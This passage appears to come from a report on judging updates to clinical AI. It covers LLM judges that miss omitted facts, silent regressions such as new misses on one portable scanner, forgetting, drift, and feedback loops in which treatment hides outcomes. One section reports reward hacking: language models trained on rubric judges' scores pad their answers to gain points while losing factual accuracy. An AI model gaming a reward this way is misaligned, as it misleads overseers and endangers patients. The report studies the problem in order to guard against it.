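High agreement can also come from a judge that misses every dangerous output. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 AI-written notes, some of which leave out an instruction to seek emergency care. Clinicians and the judge each label every note safe or unsafe. In both versions of the example, the judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones:

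| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge caught | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes | 50 | 95 |
| Safe notes the judge flagged | 5 | 5 |
| **Agreement with clinicians** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Sensitivity to unsafe notes** | **90%** | **0%** |

Percent agreement has the same weakness that accuracy had with the X-rays. When unsafe notes are rare, a judge that passed everything would agree with clinicians 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, does better. It falls from 0.80 in the first column to about −0.05 in the second. But the count of unsafe notes that the judge missed is the clearest evidence.

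Real judges have produced results close to those in the right-hand column. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that Gershon and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers from a pediatric decision-support system. The judges' safety ratings agreed with physicians' ratings when the prompt asked for a graded scale. When it asked for pass or fail, the judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of several models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge.

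Judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions, which made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes. Fox and colleagues tested this with 495 pairs of notes, each containing a clean note and a copy with one error. In 293 of the copies a fact was missing, and in the other 202 something was added or altered. The eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

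AUC is a useful metric because it separates a better ranking from a change of threshold. When the prompt for one yes-or-no judge design asked only whether a note was faithful to the conversation, the judge flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the clean notes. When the prompt also asked whether the note was complete, those shares rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. The AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, which shows that the judge had mostly become more likely to flag any note.

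Fox and colleagues had more success when they had the software first list the facts in the conversation and then check each one against the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. That is a large improvement, but it still misses nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Most of these tests used one family of models and allowed little reasoning. With a model from another family, one of the original designs caught about 20% at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so the exact figures depend on the model, but that model also missed most of the notes with omissions.

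### When the judge's score picks the version

A judge that only reports scores can be wrong without affecting anyone. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that once a team uses the scores to decide which version goes live, the judge becomes part of the intervention, because its blind spots help determine what patients get. They apply this even when a person carries out the decision, as long as the score determined it.

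Suppose a judge catches four in five false additions to a note and no omissions. In 100 notes, the deployed scribe makes 10 false additions and 5 omissions, each in a different note. The judge catches 8 of these errors and passes 92 notes. A candidate makes 5 false additions and 15 omissions, again each in a different note, so the judge catches 4 and passes 96. The gate releases the candidate because its score is 4 points higher, although the number of faulty notes has risen from 15 to 20.

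Two studies have measured a similar effect in models trained directly on a judge's scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to score well on medical rubrics. Three other AI models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not have it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness and lost about 0.9 for factual correctness.

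The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving things out, so a model can raise its score by adding material. A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With a weak judge, the share of newly earned points that all three other models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

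*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria that physicians had written and the developers kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of this divergence to adding up rubric points. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

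The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to see what the rubric rewarded. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missed emergency by meeting a few easy criteria, and a gate that averages its metrics has the same flaw. The researchers next grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, and they added conditions that cancelled a group's points. With these changes, the physicians' score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

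*Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports better results from a method that rewards precision as well as coverage of the rubric. In comparisons without a rubric, the method's win rate on medical questions was 68.0%, compared with 10.6% for training on coverage alone.

AI models did the grading in these experiments, including the grading against physicians' criteria, and nobody measured harm to patients. Training also optimizes a score far more heavily than a gate does. The run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the judge's verdicts on about 150,000 answers, while a monthly gate makes twelve decisions a year. As with reuse of a test set, the risk grows when software tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), by FDA scientists, similarly warns that developers may tune a model to a benchmark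 at the expense of other tasks.

More encouragingly, Abou Mrad and colleagues found several clinical models that improved on benchmarks after developers trained them on judges' scores. In two of the reports on these models, clinicians also rated the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. None of the studies prospectively compared training on a judge's labels with training on clinicians' labels, so it is unclear how much the judge's errors worsen the trained model.

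### A comparison the judge has no part in

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using the judge to find promising candidates and basing the release decision on independent clinical evidence. The maker would run the candidate and the deployed model on the same sealed cases. Assessors who had no part in building the judge or choosing the candidate would then compare the outputs without knowing which version produced each one or how the judge scored it. The maker would set the acceptance criteria beforehand and count harms separately from overall quality.

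A maker should also fix the judge's model, prompt and rubric before a comparison, and score both versions with the same judge. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the provider updates the judge's model between two rounds, a candidate's higher score may come from that update.

A blinded comparison can be fairly small. With 100 visits, clinicians would have to prefer the candidate's note in at least 59 to show that it was better at the 5% significance level. At ten minutes a pair, each clinician would spend about 17 hours reading. But a test of this size can't measure rare dangerous errors well. If 2% of notes left out an emergency instruction, a sample of 100 would contain about two such notes. The maker would have to add visits in which the doctor gave an emergency instruction,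 and report those results separately so they don't distort the overall figures.

Few developers do this much checking. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human experts check the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their requirements as proposals that still need testing, and they would require less for changes that are narrow, low-risk and easy to reverse. For example, a new prompt that only shortens a scribe's sentences might need a blinded comparison on stored visits and some monitoring after release. They would want a broad, high-risk change that is hard to undo to be tested prospectively in the clinic where doctors will use it.

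## Silent regressions

The fifth premise is that the update does not make the model worse for any important group of patients. An update changes many answers at once, removing some errors and adding others, and the gate's overall scores measure only the net effect. A silent regression is a set of new errors, on some cases or patients, that those scores do not show.

Drift and bio-creep can look the same to a doctor who notices more mistakes, but they have different causes. Drift is a change in the world, such as a new mix of patients, that alters the performance of an unchanged model. Bio-creep is a decline in average performance over several updates. A silent regression can happen in a single update, even when the patients stay the same and average performance rises.

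### Twelve misses on one scanner

The candidate model that found 176 of the 200 pneumothoraces also did better than the deployed model on the normal X-rays, where it corrected 46 false alarms and raised 18 new ones. Over the whole test set, it corrected 60 of the deployed model's 224 errors and made 30 new ones.

| | Deployed model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Sensitivity | 87.0% | 88.0% |
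| Specificity | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Sensitivity on one portable scanner (40 pneumothoraces) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Sensitivity on all other scanners (160 pneumothoraces) | 86.9% | 95.6% |

Every headline metric improves, and the candidate would also pass a stricter gate than a naive one, because its gain in specificity is statistically significant in the paired test (p < 0.001) and its sensitivity is non-inferior with a 5-point margin. But all 12 of the newly missed pneumothoraces come from one portable scanner, where the deployed model finds 35 of 40 and the candidate finds 23. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, who are among the patients for whom a missed collapsed lung is most dangerous.

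The overall accuracy gives almost no information about new errors. A candidate could reach 90.3% by fixing 30 errors and making none, or by fixing all 224 and making 194 new ones. Machine-learning researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

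NFR = Pr(new model wrong | old model right)

This candidate's rate is 30 in 1,776 (1.7%) over all the X-rays, 12 in 174 (6.9%) among the pneumothoraces, and 12 in 35 (34%) among the pneumothoraces from the portable scanner.

### New errors in real updates

A Norwegian study counted such changes in a commercial product. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 screening examinations. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The number of cancers with the top score of 10 changed as follows:

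| | Version 1.7 | Gained | Lost | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 58 | 11 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 23 | 24 | 89 |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, after radiologists have found no cancer at screening. The negative flip rate was 1.7% for cancers found at screening and 27% for interval cancers. The whole net gain therefore came from cancers that radiologists had already found. However, in 23 of the 58 gained cases only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious, so a high score from the model might help prevent misses in similar cases.

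Some of the 24 losses among interval cancers may not matter, because many such cancers cannot be seen on the earlier mammogram and the old version's high score may have been luck. The 11 losses among cancers found at screening are harder to dismiss. In three of them, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. A lower score would not necessarily lead to a missed cancer, but it could reduce the number of radiologists who read the examination. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that used version 1.7, two radiologists read examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest, so each of the 11 women would have lost the second reading under that rule.

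Vendors often update tools built on language models by swapping in a newer model. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for which patients. Newer versions mostly scored higher, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57.4%, down from 64.7% for its predecessor, Qwen 3.7 Max. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Epstein, a general practitioner, says vendors rarely tell practices which model their software uses, so a doctor may not know that the model has changed.

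A newer model can be better on average and still fail on cases the older one got right. Sheng and Lu studied updates within four families of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models used as graders. With one of its prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct assessments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. These results suggest that an AI grader can also regress after an update, and that returning to an old version brings back old errors, though neither study used medical tasks.

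### Forgetting

One cause of new errors is that a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, adjusts those weights to fit the new cases. Nothing in ordinary training protects what the model learned from older cases. Researchers call a severe loss of that earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

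In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), standard fine-tuning on medical data cut a language model's average score on general tests from 86.1 to 81.3, while a modified training method kept it at 84.5. Models fine-tuned for one medical task can also become worse at following instructions. To counter this, *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) averages the weights of a clinical model with those of a general one, and reports that the merged models kept most of their clinical and instruction-following abilities.

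*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no forgetting on German-language general tests after further training on clinical text, and in several cases the scores rose slightly. But a stable average doesn't rule out negative flips, because newly right answers can cancel out newly wrong ones.

The usual protection against forgetting is rehearsal, which means mixing older data into the new training set. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) mixed 83% general data with 17% medical data. The maker of the pneumothorax model already retrains on old and new cases together, which should limit forgetting. But rehearsal protects a group of patients only if the old data include enough of their cases.

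Medical language models can also change answers that should have stayed the same. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a liver-cancer guideline that changed its definition of high-risk patients but not the next step for patients with normal test results. A model that learned the new guideline too broadly might change its answer about the next step as well. Training questions that put changed and unchanged cases side by side helped models distinguish them.

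### Feedback from a few departments

Feedback rarely covers all patients evenly. Kadoury and colleagues found that clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute rated 14.9% of the reports that the AI models returned. If one department supplies most of the feedback, each retraining fits the model more closely to that department's patients and equipment.

Uneven feedback could produce the pattern on the portable scanner. Many intensive-care patients already have chest drains, so when clinicians reject flags on treated patients, the resulting false labels will be concentrated among portable X-rays. The candidate will learn to label a collapsed lung on these images as normal. Careful corrections from the emergency department will improve it on the other scanners, and its average score will rise.

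### Shortcuts and hidden stratification

A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the disease. The best-known medical example is a pneumothorax model trained on a large public set of chest X-rays, which Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain.

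About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a chest drain, so doctors had already treated them. The model's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a difference not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, where a single label covers distinct groups of cases that nobody has recorded separately.

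Their work concerned single models, but an update can make such a gap wider. Suppose that 160 of the 200 test pneumothoraces have drains, and that the latest training data contain many more drains than before:

| Pneumothoraces found | Deployed model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (160) | 144 | 152 |
| Without a chest drain (40) | 30 | 24 |
| All (200) | 174 | 176 |

Sensitivity again rises from 87% to 88%, but the candidate model has improved only on patients whose doctors already know about the collapsed lung. It has become worse on patients whose treatment could change because of a flag.

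Negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The Mayo Clinic model needed this kind of update to learn three more types of implant. Flips can also affect cases on which the old model was highly confident, for example because of spurious correlations, according to the same paper. A maker who checks only borderline cases can therefore miss new errors.

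### How a more accurate model can harm its users

Clinicians learn from experience where a model tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the model on these patients and makes worse decisions about them.

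Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers in a simple game. Each worker judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about all blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead choose a calculation that was always right but earned nothing.

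After 75 objects, most groups received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. Those who faced new kinds of error did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed, because they had to learn the new pattern. Their results later stabilised.

A worker who knew the original pattern perfectly would accept Marvin's advice on 80% of objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all of the updated Marvin's errors would fall on objects for which the worker had learned to trust its advice. If the worker kept accepting advice on the same objects, average earnings would fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

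The harm could be smaller in a hospital than in this game because radiologists can read an X-ray, whereas the workers could not judge the objects themselves. But it could also be larger because the workers learned after every decision whether they had been right. Radiologists often don't find out for days, if at all, so they may keep an outdated habit for longer. The small study of British mammography readers suggests that expertise gives limited protection. If radiologists were affected as strongly as those readers, they would catch about 5 of the 12 newly missed pneumothoraces after seeing the candidate's negative results, compared with 8 or 9 unaided.

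An update can also affect users differently, as Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*. In the scanner example, the model's sensitivity would rise to about 96% for a radiologist in the emergency department but fall to 57.5% for one who reads for intensive care. Martinez and colleagues trained updates for individual users, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average. Doing this for a clinical model would mean testing a separate version for every user.

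When an update changes the type of errors a model makes, users have to adjust even if the new errors are no more harmful. *Towards Automated Spine Fracture Detection on Whole-Body CT of Polytraumatized Patients* compared two versions of a fracture detector on 100 scans. Sensitivity rose from 87% to 97%, but the number of scans with three or more false marks rose from 35 to 96. Most of the old version's false marks were on the disks between vertebrae, and most of the new version's were on bony structures. A check on false alarms before release would have caught the increase but not this shift, which meant that radiologists who had learned to ignore marks on disks now had to watch for a different mistake.

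### Reviewing the newly wrong cases

The easiest check is to list the cases that the deployed model got right and the candidate got wrong. This candidate has 30 such cases, which a radiologist could review in about half an hour at a minute each. If the 12 new misses were spread evenly, two or three would come from the portable scanner, so the problem would be obvious to a radiologist who saw all 12 there.

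The test cases have to stay sealed, so the maker should do this review on its tuning data or have the gate report only the number of new errors for each scanner and each department.

Examining new errors is better than setting a fixed limit on their number. A limit of 20 would block this candidate, but it would also block one that fixed 200 errors and introduced 30 harmless false alarms. Some changes in a language model's answers are only random variation. When Epstein ran the same model twice with identical settings, 2.8% of the results differed. A maker should therefore run both versions several times before counting an answer as newly wrong.

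### Fixed suites of critical cases

Software engineers keep old faults from returning with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. For the pneumothorax model, the suite might contain 50 X-rays that any acceptable version should read correctly, including some showing large pneumothoraces, some taken with portable machines and some of children. Any failure would block the release, whatever the average score.

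The cases need to be very clear, because a candidate that is right on 98% of such X-rays has only a 36% chance of passing all 50. Even if the 50 cases were a random sample of critical X-rays, passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. If the maker adds past failures to the suite and also trains the model on them, a pass may show only that the model has memorised them.

A test's answer key can also go out of date. One of Epstein's questions asked how long a teenager should take preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. The answer key came from a 2017 review, but the guideline had since changed. Of the 28 models, 19 were marked wrong for giving the current answer and 8 were marked right for giving the old one. In a regression suite, an error like this would block a correct update every month until somebody noticed. Someone should therefore be responsible for checking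 the suite's answers, and the suite should include both questions whose answers have changed and questions whose answers should stay the same.

### Testing each subgroup

A gate can also apply a non-inferiority test to each important group. Feng and colleagues note that an overall metric may improve while performance worsens for minority subgroups. Their procedure for reusing test data lets a maker include subgroup performance in its definition of an acceptable update. In the Montreal system, each model's label lists performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how the scan was taken.

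The difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose a candidate gave the same answer as the deployed model on all 40 pneumothoraces from the portable scanner. That is the best evidence of stability the test could provide, but it would not rule out a 5-point loss. A candidate that newly missed 5% of such cases would still have a 13% chance of showing no new misses in a sample of 40:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

To bring that chance below 5%, the maker would need at least 59 pneumothoraces with no new misses. Real candidates disagree with the deployed model more often than that. If the two models disagreed on 13% of pneumothoraces, as they do over the whole test set, a candidate that was truly as good as the deployed model would pass a test with a 5-point margin only about one time in five. A 5-point margin requires about 320 pneumothoraces, all from this one scanner, or about 3,200 X-rays if a tenth of them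 show a pneumothorax.

A wider margin makes the test usable. With a margin of 15 points, the candidate that lost 30 points would clearly fail, and one as good as the current model would pass about 84% of the time. But a candidate could also pass while missing several more of every 40 pneumothoraces in very sick patients than the current model does. Testing more groups, like testing more metrics, also makes a good candidate more likely to fail. If the test set had 40 pneumothoraces from each of five scanners, a candidate as good as the current model would pass all five tests only about 40% of the time.

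Subgroup tests of this size can therefore detect very large losses in performance in a few groups the maker has chosen in advance. To detect smaller losses, the maker has to collect more cases from the groups where an error would do the most harm.

### Penalising new errors in training

The previous checks reject a bad candidate after the maker has trained it. Bansal and colleagues instead changed the training so that it would produce fewer new errors. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. They added a penalty:

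Total loss = L + λ × (L on the cases that the old model got right)

With λ at 1, an error on a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as any other error.

They measured compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which is one minus the negative flip rate. When they retrained models for three tasks without the penalty, compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Retraining raised its AUC from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model got 60% of the old model's correct answers wrong. The old models had learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, so a monthly update to a mature model should change much less. With the penalty, the new models lost little performance for the first gains in compatibility, but increasingly more for further gains.

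Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, adapted the idea to models that rank patients by risk. They paired intensive-care patients who died in hospital with ones who survived, and looked at the pairs the old model had ranked correctly. Ordinary retraining kept 94.7% of these correct. Retraining with a penalty kept 96.6%, which cut the number of newly wrong pairs by about a third.

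The study reported no significant loss of AUC, but the measured change was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.030 to 0.011), so the penalty could have lowered AUC by up to 0.03. Of the 121 combinations of settings, 57 significantly improved compatibility without a significant fall in AUC. The study did not test whether doctors worked better with the more compatible models.

A penalty works only on the training cases and depends on their labels being correct. It does little for patients imaged on the portable scanner if few of their X-rays are in the training data. If radiologists have accepted some of the deployed model's errors, those errors are labeled as correct, and the penalty makes the candidate more likely to repeat them.

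A maker could also keep the deployed model running alongside the candidate. Sheng and Lu sketch a system that sends cases with a high risk of a negative flip back to the old model, but no single warning signal worked best for every task and update. For pneumothorax, a simpler system would flag an X-ray if either model does. On the test set, this would find 188 of the 200 pneumothoraces, including 35 of the 40 from the portable scanner, with 216 false alarms instead of the deployed model's 198. That looks worthwhile, but the hospital would have to test and maintain the pair as one product, and it could not add another model every month.

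### Subgroups nobody has listed

Results can be broken down by scanner only if someone recorded which scanner was used. If the maker removed that information from the image files to protect privacy, the scanner's 40 pneumothoraces would be mixed in with the other 160. Listing every possible group is also impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes, taken two at a time, define 180 groups. If two independent attributes each apply to a fifth of patients, only about 8 of the 200 pneumothoraces would have both.

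Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding unlisted groups, two of which rely on experts. Experts can label more detailed categories in advance, which revealed that a hip-fracture model with 98.1% sensitivity found only 90.0% of subtle fractures. This labelling takes a lot of time and finds only the groups that the experts think of. A radiologist can also look for patterns among the model's errors, which revealed the chest-drain problem but can easily miss rare groups.

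Software can also sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. In the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one, so a radiologist shown both would probably have noticed the difference. In a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the groups that mattered.

More recent work explains why such searches can fail. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which imaging models fail do not always match the attributes developers have recorded. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), performance can depend on properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. Clustering may also miss these properties, because it usually relies on the model's own internal representation of the images, and training tends to remove them from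 that representation.

A radiologist who looked at the pneumothorax model's 12 newly missed X-rays together would have a fair chance of noticing that they were all bedside images, even without a scanner label. But if the test set contained no X-rays from that scanner, testing could not reveal the regression, and the hospital could discover it only by monitoring live cases after release.

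## When patients change and when the model changes its own data

The sixth premise is that future patients resemble the tested ones. A held-out test set samples past patients, so its results apply to next month's patients only if the two groups are alike in whatever affects the model's performance. The groups can differ because hospitals and diseases change, or because clinicians act on the model's output, which changes what happens to patients and what the hospital records about them.

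### Four kinds of drift

Inputs drift when the data reaching the model look different but the disease stays the same, as can happen when a hospital replaces an X-ray machine. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warn that differences between scanners and imaging protocols can bias a model. Pathology slides also look different depending on how a laboratory fixes, stains and scans the tissue. Software can even out some of these differences in appearance, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, but it cannot correct for a different mix of disease.

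Prevalence drift means a disease becomes more or less common. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the rate rises to 2% when the hospital becomes a trauma centre. If the deployed model's sensitivity and specificity stay at 87% and 89%, the share of its flags that are correct rises from 7% to 14%. But its predicted risks, if they were right before, are now about half what they should be.

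The link between inputs and outcome can also change, which researchers call concept drift. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. As the technology improves, patients with the same test results become more likely to survive, so a model trained on older records underestimates their chances.

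Finally, labelling practice can drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration shifted over time in models for delirium and sepsis, whose labels came from the billing codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The study's kidney injury model took its labels from a fixed rule applied to laboratory values, which is less likely to change. The researchers suspected that coding practice explained the difference but did not test this.

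### Old test cases or recent ones

A fixed test set favours models that suit past patients. Suppose a new machine now takes half of a hospital's X-rays, but all 2,000 test images predate it. A candidate retrained on recent cases finds 172 of the 200 pneumothoraces in the test set, two fewer than the deployed model, so the gate rejects it. On 200 pneumothoraces from the new machine, the candidate would find 180 and the deployed model only 150. Across the hospital's current patients, the candidate's sensitivity would be 88%, compared with 81% for the deployed model.

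A rolling test set, which the maker refills with recent cases, would have caught this, but its scores from different months are not comparable. With 200 new pneumothoraces each month, chance would often move an unchanged model's measured sensitivity by 3 points and occasionally by 7. Running both models on the same cases keeps each monthly decision fair, but it doesn't show whether a year of updates has helped. The maker has to keep old versions and test them on new cases too to find that out.

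A rolling set can also lead the maker to update the model for a temporary change. If a candidate trains on X-rays from a severe flu season and passes a test on X-rays from the same season, it may go into use just as the season ends. Retraining more often does not always help, either. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the unchanged model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every quarter gave an average AUC of 0.892, no better than retraining every six months.

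A reasonable compromise is to require the updated model to do better on recent cases and be non-inferior on older cases of the kinds the hospital still sees. A recent set that covers a full year includes every season but is slow to reflect changes. For example, if a new machine took over all X-rays at the start of October, its images would make up only a quarter of the test cases by the end of December.

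### Learning how strict the gate should be

The best approval rule depends on how fast patients are changing and how good the candidates are, which the maker does not know in advance. The rules that limit bio-creep also lose their guarantees when the ranking of models changes over time. Jean Feng, who led the work on those rules, proposes a method that learns how strict to be in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. It works as follows:

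1. In each period, the developer adds a new model to a pool of candidates. The model does not change after that.
2. Several approval strategies run side by side. They range from approving every update to using no model at all, and each assigns weights to the models in the pool.
3. The system combines these weights and gives clinicians a weighted average of the models' predictions. For some patients it abstains, which in practice could mean leaving the case to a clinician or ordering another test.
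4. When the true answers arrive, the system reduces the weight of each strategy according to its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were:

New weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

The learning rate λ averaged 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that rate, if one strategy had a monthly loss of 0.08 and another 0.12, the worse one would still have 46% as much weight as the better one after a year. The method would therefore take a long time to settle on a strategy for a model that changes monthly.

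Abstaining counts as a fixed loss, δ, and the method guarantees that the expected average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a non-inferiority margin. This holds even if the developer proposes bad models or patients change in response to the model. But the guarantee covers the average over the whole run, so the loss in a single month can be much higher. The limit can also be loose. In the simulations, Feng set δ to the loss of the first approved model and ε to 60% of δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 1.6 times that of the first model.

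The guarantee also assumes that no model's performance worsens by more than a known amount relative to recent periods, but a new scanner could cause a larger drop overnight. It further requires a random sample of current patients with gold-standard labels in every period. Even when both conditions hold, the method controls only one metric, so sensitivity, specificity or performance in a particular group of patients could still worsen.

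No single fixed strategy did best in all four simulations, but a version of the method that searched over twelve strategies matched or beat the best fixed one in each. Feng then used intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019 to simulate a model that predicts deaths in hospital and retrains every quarter. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075. The learning method gradually moved towards that strategy and averaged about 0.08. However, the database's owners had randomly shifted admission dates within a one-year window to protect privacy, which would have smoothed out sudden changes.

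For the pneumothorax model, abstaining would be easy because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway. A product that is a changing blend of old versions would be harder to test and explain. The method also treats recorded outcomes as the truth, which is a mistake if the model's own alerts have changed them.

### When treatment hides the outcome

This problem mostly doesn't affect the pneumothorax model, because the air is on the X-ray whatever clinicians do next. It is worse for prognostic models, which predict events that treatment can prevent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

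Suppose a model of this kind assesses 1,000 patients, 120 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. It raises 200 alerts, 100 of them for patients in that group, and treatment prevents shock in 60 of those patients.

| | Without early treatment | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, shock | 100 | 40 |
| Alert, no shock | 100 | 160 |
| No alert, shock | 20 | 20 |
| No alert, no shock | 780 | 780 |
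| **Share of alerts that look correct** | **50%** | **20%** |
| **Sensitivity** | **83%** | **67%** |
| **Specificity** | **89%** | **83%** |

The model looks worse on every measure because it helped 60 patients. If treatment had prevented all 100 cases, the model's recorded sensitivity would be zero.

Suppose the model raises an alert whenever the risk is at least 30%. A version retrained on the new records estimates the flagged patients' risk at 20%, so the alerts stop. Clinicians no longer treat these patients early, and 60 more patients in every 1,000 go into shock. The next month's records show a risk of 50% again, so the following retraining brings the alerts back. Mixing in older data only delays this. Once the data include one month of records from before the model and three months of equal size from after it, the estimated risk is 27.5% and the alerts stop.

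A held-out test set drawn from the same records has the same fault. In the worst case, the 60 patients whom treatment saved have something in common, such as being younger, and the candidate learns not to flag them. If it otherwise behaves like the deployed model, the gate sees only the first two rows of this table:

| | Deployed model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in the record | 67% | 67% |
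| Specificity in the record | 83% | 89% |
| Sensitivity for shock without early treatment | 83% | 33% |
| Cases of shock in the next 1,000 patients | 60 | 120 |

The candidate has the same recorded sensitivity and fewer apparent false alarms, so the gate releases it and the number of patients who go into shock doubles. Neither keeping the test patients out of training nor using independent labels would prevent this. Independent labels help when a clinician's answer reflects the model's suggestion. Here, expert reviewers would correctly agree that the 60 patients never went into shock, but the data don't show what would have happened without the alert.

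### How much damage retraining could do

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes feedback loops in which a model's effect on future data degrades its performance. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022) warns that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it. This could happen, for example, if clinicians accept the model's errors and those errors become training labels.

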